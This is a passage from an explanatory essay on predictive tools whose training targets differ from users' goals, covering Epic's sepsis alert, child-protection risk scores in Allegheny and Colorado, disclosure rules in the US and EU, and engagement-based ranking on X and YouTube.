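For the hospital score, Y\* is medical need and Y is spending. Access to care affects Y even when Y\* stays the same, so spending is a worse measure of need for people with poor access. A different problem arises when an arrow runs from D to Y, meaning that professionals' decisions help determine the label. A child-protection score that predicts foster-care placement has this problem, and so did a widely used sepsis alert.

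### A sepsis alert that learned from clinicians' actions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before staff notice it. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly scored each patient from 0 to 100, and a high score triggered an alert.

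Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and it could not learn to catch the cases they missed. Its inputs also included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment.

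Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An evaluation at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one that US health agencies use, found 0.63. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

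Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, directly tested whether the model was following clinicians. They recalculated its accuracy on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan without the predictions made after staff first suspected sepsis. They estimated the time of first suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal poor blood flow).

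| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that point and before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row covers the period when a warning would be most useful, and there the model did no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition.

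Sepsis is also harder to predict early because there is less data. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two rows, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the difficulty of early prediction may explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the rest is probably due to its use of clinicians' actions.

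*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the median warning time was 0 minutes. Epic defended the model by pointing to organizations that had published evidence that it benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). Late alerts could still benefit patients, for example by prompting staff to finish a treatment they have begun.

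### Changing the target

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis.

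Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not influence the treatments that helped define sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and it did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order. The new version therefore seems to give real early warning, though its accuracy still depends on which clinical action is taken as the point when clinicians recognized sepsis.

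The improvement may not be entirely due to the new target, because Epic also changed the type of model and introduced local training. False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Measured performance also depends on which scores researchers count. A patient may receive hundreds of scores, and most evaluations use only the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 by that method but 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

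Clinicians' decisions still affect the new target. Wong and colleagues identified suspected infection from a culture and antibiotics, so they did not count patients whom clinicians never treated. The target's timing may also be wrong. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The median warning in Wong and colleagues' study came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before onset, depending on the health system. At some hospitals, a typical correct alert might therefore arrive after these clinicians would have started antibiotics, though sepsis may look more obvious in a written case than on a busy ward.

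After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the cost score, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost as the model's target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without requiring doctors to use the score differently.

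### Telling clinicians in the United States

Disclosure leaves a tool's target unchanged and relies on users to take it into account. In the United States, the main disclosure rule for these tools comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

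Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to provide 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its accuracy and its maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output and unsuitable uses. Developers must describe the attributes in plain language but may put the description behind a link instead of beside the score.

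Doctors could have learned from a specific entry under "output" that the hospital score predicted next year's spending. A vague entry, such as "a risk score from 0 to 100", would not have helped. The rule also covers only predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a score that a hospital buys separately could fall outside it.

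The requirement is about to end. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes, which it calls AI "model cards", as part of a broader deregulation plan. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule of October 2026 dropped many of the other proposed cuts, but it does eliminate the model cards, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027. Developers may still publish the information voluntarily.

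### Telling clinicians in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets disclosure duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems would probably include a sepsis alert, as a medical device, and a score that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

Article 13 requires developers to give clear instructions to organizations that use their systems. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and help users interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and give relevant information about its training data. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

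Neither article plainly requires a developer to tell clinicians which label the model predicts, and a statement of intended purpose may not reveal it. The hospital score's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, and its accuracy at predicting cost was similar for Black and White patients. A developer could report both facts without mentioning the gap in health. The Act does require developers to describe what a system "is designed to optimise for", but in the technical documentation they must prepare for regulators under Annex IV.

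Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to these tools. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Whether clinicians would use the information

Direct evidence is lacking on whether clinicians read source attributes or change their decisions after reading them. This supports ONC's complaint that nobody has demonstrated the attributes' clinical utility, but it does not show that they are useless. The requirement will have lasted only about two years, and clinicians may not read a description behind a link. In the more encouraging trial of traffic-light accuracy ratings, described earlier, doctors saw a new rating for each case.

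Hospitals have been slow to act on published evaluations of the sepsis model. The Michigan results appeared in 2021 and the second version in 2022, yet Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations still used the first version in August 2025. By then 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, had adopted the second. Switching takes work because hospitals must match the model's inputs to their own records and may need to retrain it. Even so, a fact sheet may have little effect on busy doctors if published evidence of poor accuracy is slow to change what hospitals buy.

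Obermeyer and colleagues' simulations suggest how much disclosure could achieve under ideal conditions. If doctors knew that the score predicted cost and could judge sickness as well as the retrained model, they could choose the sickest patients at each score level. The group they enrolled would be 26.9% Black and have 6.4% of all active chronic conditions. Selecting patients by predicted health alone would raise these figures to 29.2% and 7.6%. Doctors could therefore gain most of the benefit of changing the target, but they would need a good measure of each patient's health as well as a warning about the score.

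## A child-protection score that predicted foster care

US child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect. They can't visit every family, so staff decide within minutes which reports to investigate. Some agencies give staff a risk score computed from government records. The best-studied scores estimate the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years, but staff are trying to judge whether the child is safe now. As with the hospital score, the target differs from the users' goal, but here the score seems to have helped.

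These tools may soon spread further. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes a federal issue brief from this year that promotes them.

### From a hotline call to a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A call screener takes the report, gathers records on the people involved and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a supervisor can still decline to investigate them by going through an override process.

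In the first version, one model estimated each child's chance of removal from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Staff saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the report. A score of 17 could therefore mean that one child was likely to enter foster care, or that someone was likely to call again about a sibling.

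Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five people meet there each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After someone reads the caller's account aloud, a team member looks up the score, and the team talks until it agrees on what to do. About 30% of reports lead to an investigation. *Sibyl* (2021) describes how supervisors in a Colorado county send the few cases of serious, immediate danger straight to investigation, so teams there mostly see less urgent reports.

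The developers trained the Colorado model on about 500,000 past records. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child protection, and the model does not use the current allegation. Its AUROC is 0.76. The predicted chance of removal is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a child who scores 15 and 48% for a child who scores 20. The display showed these percentages in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score. That scale makes a 20 look slightly worse than a 15, although the predicted risk is more than three times as high.

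Removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records, but it is also the agency's own decision. Like the first sepsis alert, a model trained on removals can learn to miss the cases that professionals missed. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the earlier decision to investigate a call can also change the likelihood of the outcome these tools predict.

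### What Allegheny staff knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of these staff knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. The county published documentation for the public but deliberately told staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

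Staff tried to work out for themselves what affected the score. Call screeners made informal bets on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were correct, such as that a long history of reports raises the score. Others were wrong or too general. Staff thought that listing more people raised the score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but listing more children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then watched a score rise after new allegations were added. The Allegheny tool has used broad categories of allegation since 2018. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like these led some staff to distrust the tool.

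Staff understood the tool's target better. They told Kawakami and colleagues that their job was to make sure children were safe in the near term, whereas the tool predicted events over two years. They gave examples where a high score might not indicate immediate danger. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each call adds to the history that raises the score. A teenager whose family has a long record may score high when the only complaint is about skipping school.

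Some staff thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for their decisions, while others found it a useful complement to their own focus. Someone can hold the first view and still believe the two-year forecast, although a county official had attributed such reservations to a lack of trust in the score. In Lee and See's terms, these staff knew much about the tool's purpose but little about its process.

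*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), a follow-up paper, reports that the county had meant the tool to complement staff members' attention to immediate danger, but that staff were unsure how to combine the two even when they knew what the tool predicted.

Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some staff said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". An outside observer could easily mistake this deference for automation bias, but explaining the model better would do little to reduce it. The interviews covered only 13 participants from one office, so they can't show how common any of this was.

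### When the displayed scores were wrong

For part of the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault fed it some incorrect inputs, often zeros where the records held real values. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those over which staff had no discretion.

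Staff paid attention to the tool. After the launch, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The next table shows what staff did when the display was wrong.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
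| Score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share no matter how low the displayed score was. Later decisions suggest that they had noticed real problems. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

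Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 57% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, and below the top band of scores they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. Some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved an investigation anyway, so the 57% is not an error rate. Staff who disagreed with the label had to do extra work, which could explain why they often followed it.

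De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught so many errors because they could still hear the call and look up the original records, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could not test these explanations. The results may also slightly overstate how well staff did, since some records changed after the call and the recalculated scores reflect those changes. The researchers expect this to have mattered less than the fault itself.

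A more basic limit on what the fault can reveal is that the study's "correct" score is the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. Staff who moved towards it were correcting for bad data, which is different from correcting for the gap between a child's risk of future removal and their present safety.

The same difficulty arises in judging whether staff or the tool decide better. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran an earlier comparison after the county sent them better data. Measured against the tool's own target, staff using the tool were right for 50.4% of children, and the tool alone would have been right for 48.4%. In the earlier data, the tool was ahead, 51.0% to 46.5%. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading staff on the tool's target to judging a player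 at a game they aren't playing, and they now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

Their finding on race held in the new data. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, while staff using it investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. More children overall would have been investigated under the tool-only rule, but the relative gap would also have been larger, with Black children 36% more likely than White children to be investigated, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions.

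### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills had statewide hospital records, so they did not have to grade anyone on the tool's target. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomized which families' scores teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Consulting the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they may have looked at it without writing it down in others.

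The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies. Counting started 30 days after the report so that care investigators arranged would not distort the results. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children the agency removed during the trial and those it did not.

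Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the evidence for this drop is weaker than for the index, with a p-value of 0.068. All six components of the index moved in the right direction. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell by 60%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had specified the six components beforehand but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

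Teams achieved this while investigating the same share of families overall and the same share of high-scoring children. With or without the tool, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates. Grimon and Mills give several reasons that help explain this. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history, and does not allow one for others. Many high-scoring children also already had open cases or had recently been investigated. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

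When teams could see the score, they chose different children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. Investigators, who did not routinely see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

According to meeting notes, teams that could see the score mentioned siblings and custody more often and were more likely to distinguish new events from old ones. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The score may have helped by summing up the family's history, leaving teams more time to consider the new allegation. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's past. If so, exactly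 what the score predicted may have mattered little.

### Predicted risk and the benefit of acting

The children at highest risk of harm are not necessarily those an investigation would help most. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* distinguishes tools that identify the riskiest cases from tools that identify the most responsive ones, where acting would change the outcome most.

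Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm without an investigation and a 38% chance with one, perhaps because the agency already works with the family. Another child's chance would fall from 15% to 5%. A tool that ranks children by risk would put the first child higher, but investigating the second would prevent five times as much harm. Estimating the benefit is harder than estimating the risk, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without an investigation.

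Grimon and Mills suggest that staff in the trial were weighing this benefit, using the score to gauge the level of risk and also asking what another visit would add. This would explain how outcomes improved while investigation rates stayed flat. But the trial can't separate this explanation from a simpler one, that staff became better at judging risk from information the score leaves out. Several of the paper's results suggest that they did. Teams using the tool chose children with a higher predicted risk of hospital visits, and the mathematical model in the paper's appendix reproduces the main findings by assuming that staff only try to estimate risk accurately. Under either explanation, the investigations appear to have done more good.

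Could the agency have done better by letting the score decide? The law did not allow the researchers to test this directly, so they simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. The rule disagrees with staff about two groups of children:

- For children whom staff investigated and the rule would skip, the simulation assumes that skipping them does no harm. This favours the rule.
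- For children whom staff skipped and the rule would investigate, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values.

Staff with the tool still did better at realistic values, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the first assumption is so generous, I expect a real version of the rule to do worse than the simulated one.

The simulation also covers only this tool, which has no access to the caller's account. A system that could read the account might do much better.

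A softer alternative is a rule like Allegheny's, which requires an investigation above some threshold. Such a rule might have helped in Colorado when staff could not see the score. Children who would have scored 20 but whom staff did not investigate later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When staff could see the score, the figure was about 0.1, so they were already finding most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught.

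### Did it matter what staff knew?

Colorado's staff knew more about their tool than Allegheny's did. They knew what it predicted and which inputs it used, though not why a particular child scored high or low. Before the trial, they worked through examples of when to set the score aside. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, but state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might score high even when the new allegation does not legally count as abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarized history and did not cover every kind of future risk.

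The trial can't show whether this training explains the good results, or whether staff who knew less would have done worse, because the same trained staff handled both groups of families. It randomized only whether teams could see the score, so it does show that a score with a mismatched target can help people who treat it as one input among several.

Other features of the Colorado system could explain the result just as well. Staff heard the allegation, which the tool could not use. They decided in groups, under legal criteria that often mattered more than the score, and nobody penalized them for ignoring it. Staff in Allegheny also caught many scores that were too low despite knowing little about the model, which is another reason not to give disclosure too much credit.

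Staff can also be poorly informed about a tool at agencies that make decisions in teams. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 people at two county agencies where teams discussed the tool's output. Supervisors in particular valued the extra information, but staff reported a limited understanding of the tool and said it fitted poorly with the content of reports and with legal requirements.

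Staff elsewhere have followed a score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Showing the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. So a score can also help when staff act more on high scores. But if a tool predicts foster care and showing its score leads to more foster care, the tool will partly cause the outcome it predicts, and a model retrained on the new records would learn from placements it had influenced.

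To find out whether disclosure matters, an agency could show the score to every team and randomize what it tells them about the target.

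## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media users can't easily check how a feed ranks posts because they don't see the ones it left out, whereas hospital and child-protection staff can compare a score with a patient's records or a caller's account. Users rely on the ranking simply by reading what comes first. Many platforms choose those posts by predicting engagement, such as replying, sharing or watching for a long time. Users may instead believe that the feed shows everything their friends post, or that it picks what they would most like to see.

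### How the ranking works

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its main feed. X describes a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each candidate post, and a final score that combines the predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take one action, such as replying. Each w is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. The system makes about 60 predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI.

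Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main positive weights as of August 2026. Copying a post's link had a weight of about 20. Replying, quoting and sharing in a private message each had about 5, following the author about 4, reposting about 1 and liking 0.5. The weights reflect more than how much X values each action. People copy links far less often than they like posts, so the prediction for copying needs a large weight to affect the score.

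X then adjusts the total. For example, it multiplies the total by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and lowers it for further posts by an author who already has one in the feed.

Suppose a user follows a local historian, who doesn't follow them back. The historian posts a long piece about the user's street, and a stranger posts an insult about the party the user votes for. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's from August. The weight for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code.

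| Predicted action | Weight | Historian's post | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% → 0.15 | 6% → 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% → 0.20 | 10% → 0.50 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% → 0.02 | 1% → 0.20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% → −0.04 | 0.4% → −0.17 |
| Sum | | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| After the 0.75 multiplier for strangers | | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The stranger's post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the historian's. The next day, the user might say that they would rather have read about their street, and that they replied to the stranger only because the post annoyed them. But an angry reply adds as much to the score as a grateful one. Better predictions wouldn't help this user, because the example already assumes that every probability is right.

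The result depends on the weights. X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the user and the post's author follow each other. If the historian followed the user back, the historian's post would score 0.93 and rank first by a wide margin.

Mick reports that X now also labels posts written to attract replies and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies don't count towards their ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the change is live.

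### What users believe about their feeds

A decade ago, many people did not know that their feed was filtered. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five believed that every story from their friends and the pages they followed appeared in their News Feed. When they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

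Some participants drew conclusions about their friends from what the feed left out. Seven assumed that friends who never appeared didn't post. A few thought that a friend had left Facebook, and others that a friend had chosen not to share things with them. These mistakes about friends could affect how someone behaved. One participant, shown a hidden post, said they would have offered the friend support if they had seen it.

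Years of use did not seem to correct the belief that the feed was unfiltered. People who knew about the filtering had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than those who didn't, but they used it more actively, opening it 27 times a day on average, compared with 7. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew. Facebook gave them figures, which most users didn't have, on how many people each story reached, and the differences between stories suggested that something was filtering them.

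The sample was small and local, and Facebook users have had ten years of news coverage since. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), whose experiment appears below, cites a survey by Rathje and colleagues which found that US adults believe platforms amplify negative and hostile content but shouldn't. People who believe this have noticed a real effect of engagement ranking, even if they couldn't write down the formula.

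Researchers call users' informal explanations of a feed "folk theories". Some participants in a study by Eslami and colleagues avoided interacting with certain friends to see fewer of their posts. Others commented on their own posts to spread them further. Teenagers in an earlier study added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook favoured commercial keywords. Bucher (2016) argues that how people imagine the algorithm helps shape it. This is plausible for any system that learns from behaviour, since a user who likes a post only to keep seeing a friend's posts also supplies training data.

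Publishing the formula can create new folk theories. X's August code gave a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. Users had these numbers right but wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, and that the formula does not count reports or likes a post has already received. If a viewer has a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, the prediction lowers the score by 0.023, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

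### Do users want what they engage with?

Twitter found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when posts were ranked by engagement than when the newest posts came first. People may have preferred the ranked feed, or the ranking may have exploited habits they would rather not have, such as stopping to read an insult.

To separate these explanations, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's ranking formula at about that time used ten predictions, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including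 whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
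| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement ranking. The failure in the example of the historian and the stranger seems to be concentrated in politics, where the ranking selected angrier tweets that participants wanted less. Someone who mostly follows sport or cooking may lose nothing by using the engagement ranking.

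The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is unlike normal scrolling. The study also compared the feeds at a single point in time. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment by Guess and colleagues, which found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. There is therefore stronger evidence that engagement ranking shows people political posts they don't want than that it has a lasting effect on their attitudes.

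A defender of engagement ranking could reply that survey answers are a poor guide to what people want. Someone may tell a researcher that they want less gossip because they wish that were true, but still enjoy reading it. Answers about individual tweets are also weak evidence of what makes a good feed. Platforms record clicks from everyone but rarely have survey answers.

Milli and colleagues' data support part of this reply. They re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards the other side. If the reader's goal includes understanding people they disagree with, their stated preference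 for individual tweets is another imperfect proxy for that goal.

The problem may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better or worse. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment by other researchers that changed the feed without asking users to rate posts. It compared an engagement feed and a newest-first feed with a third that showed fewer toxic posts and gave less prominence to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed using the platform.

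### Buttons that users mistake for commands

Most feeds have buttons such as "dislike" and "not interested", but pressing one may have little or no effect on what the ranking system shows. A user who relies on the button to mean "stop showing me this" has made an understandable delegation error.

This happens because pressing "not interested" changes one term in a sum, and other terms can outweigh it. In the earlier example, suppose the user presses it on one of the stranger's posts, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that they would press it on the next one from 0.4% to 0.8%. The next post's score falls from 0.42 to 0.29, below the historian's 0.33. But if that post is more provocative and the predicted chance of a reply rises to 20%, it scores 0.66 and comes first again.

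In 2022, the non-profit Mozilla published a randomized test of four such controls on YouTube. *Does This Button Work?* describes the wider project, which collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For some volunteers, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and for a control group it sent nothing. According to *Meager and inadequate*, research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of videos, each a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. They counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

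Engadget gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Without feedback, about 2.3% of recommendations were bad by this measure. If the percentages in the table hold for recommendations in general, 1,000 recommendations would include about 23 bad ones without feedback, 20 after a user pressed "not interested" and 13 after a user rejected the channel.

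Mozilla suggests that users may see the two more effective controls as specific instructions and the two weaker ones as expressions of taste. Even the clearest instruction, "don't recommend channel", sometimes failed. Among people whose button sent it, videos from the rejected channel still made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. Some of these people may have gone back to the channel themselves, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

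*The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the findings, saying the method ignored how its controls actually work. YouTube has a point, since Mozilla judged the controls by whether they stopped similar videos, and YouTube may never have meant "not interested" to remove a whole subject. But the button can still mislead people who press it to stop similar videos.

Many users had learned from experience to distrust the buttons, perhaps too much. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations at all. Many used trial and error, and some watched videos while logged out or through a VPN, which disguises a user's connection. Yet "don't recommend channel" prevented more than 40% of bad recommendations. Someone who relies on "dislike", sees no change and gives up on all the controls will miss out on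 this more effective one.

Convenience also affects how often users give feedback. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those who could see Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 50 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls.

A platform can also increase the weight it gives a button. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter's formula weighted negative feedback heavily, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time giving it. By Mick's count, X has strengthened the weight on "not interested" by 29% since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. It raised the weight on likes by even more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" now offsets fewer predicted likes than before.

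### What European platforms must explain

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the problem by requiring an explanation and an alternative feed. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational law on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems, which choose and order what users see.

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options for changing them. They must include the most significant criteria for choosing what to suggest (Prighter, *Recommender system transparency*) and explain the parameters' relative importance. The duty is not limited to the largest platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

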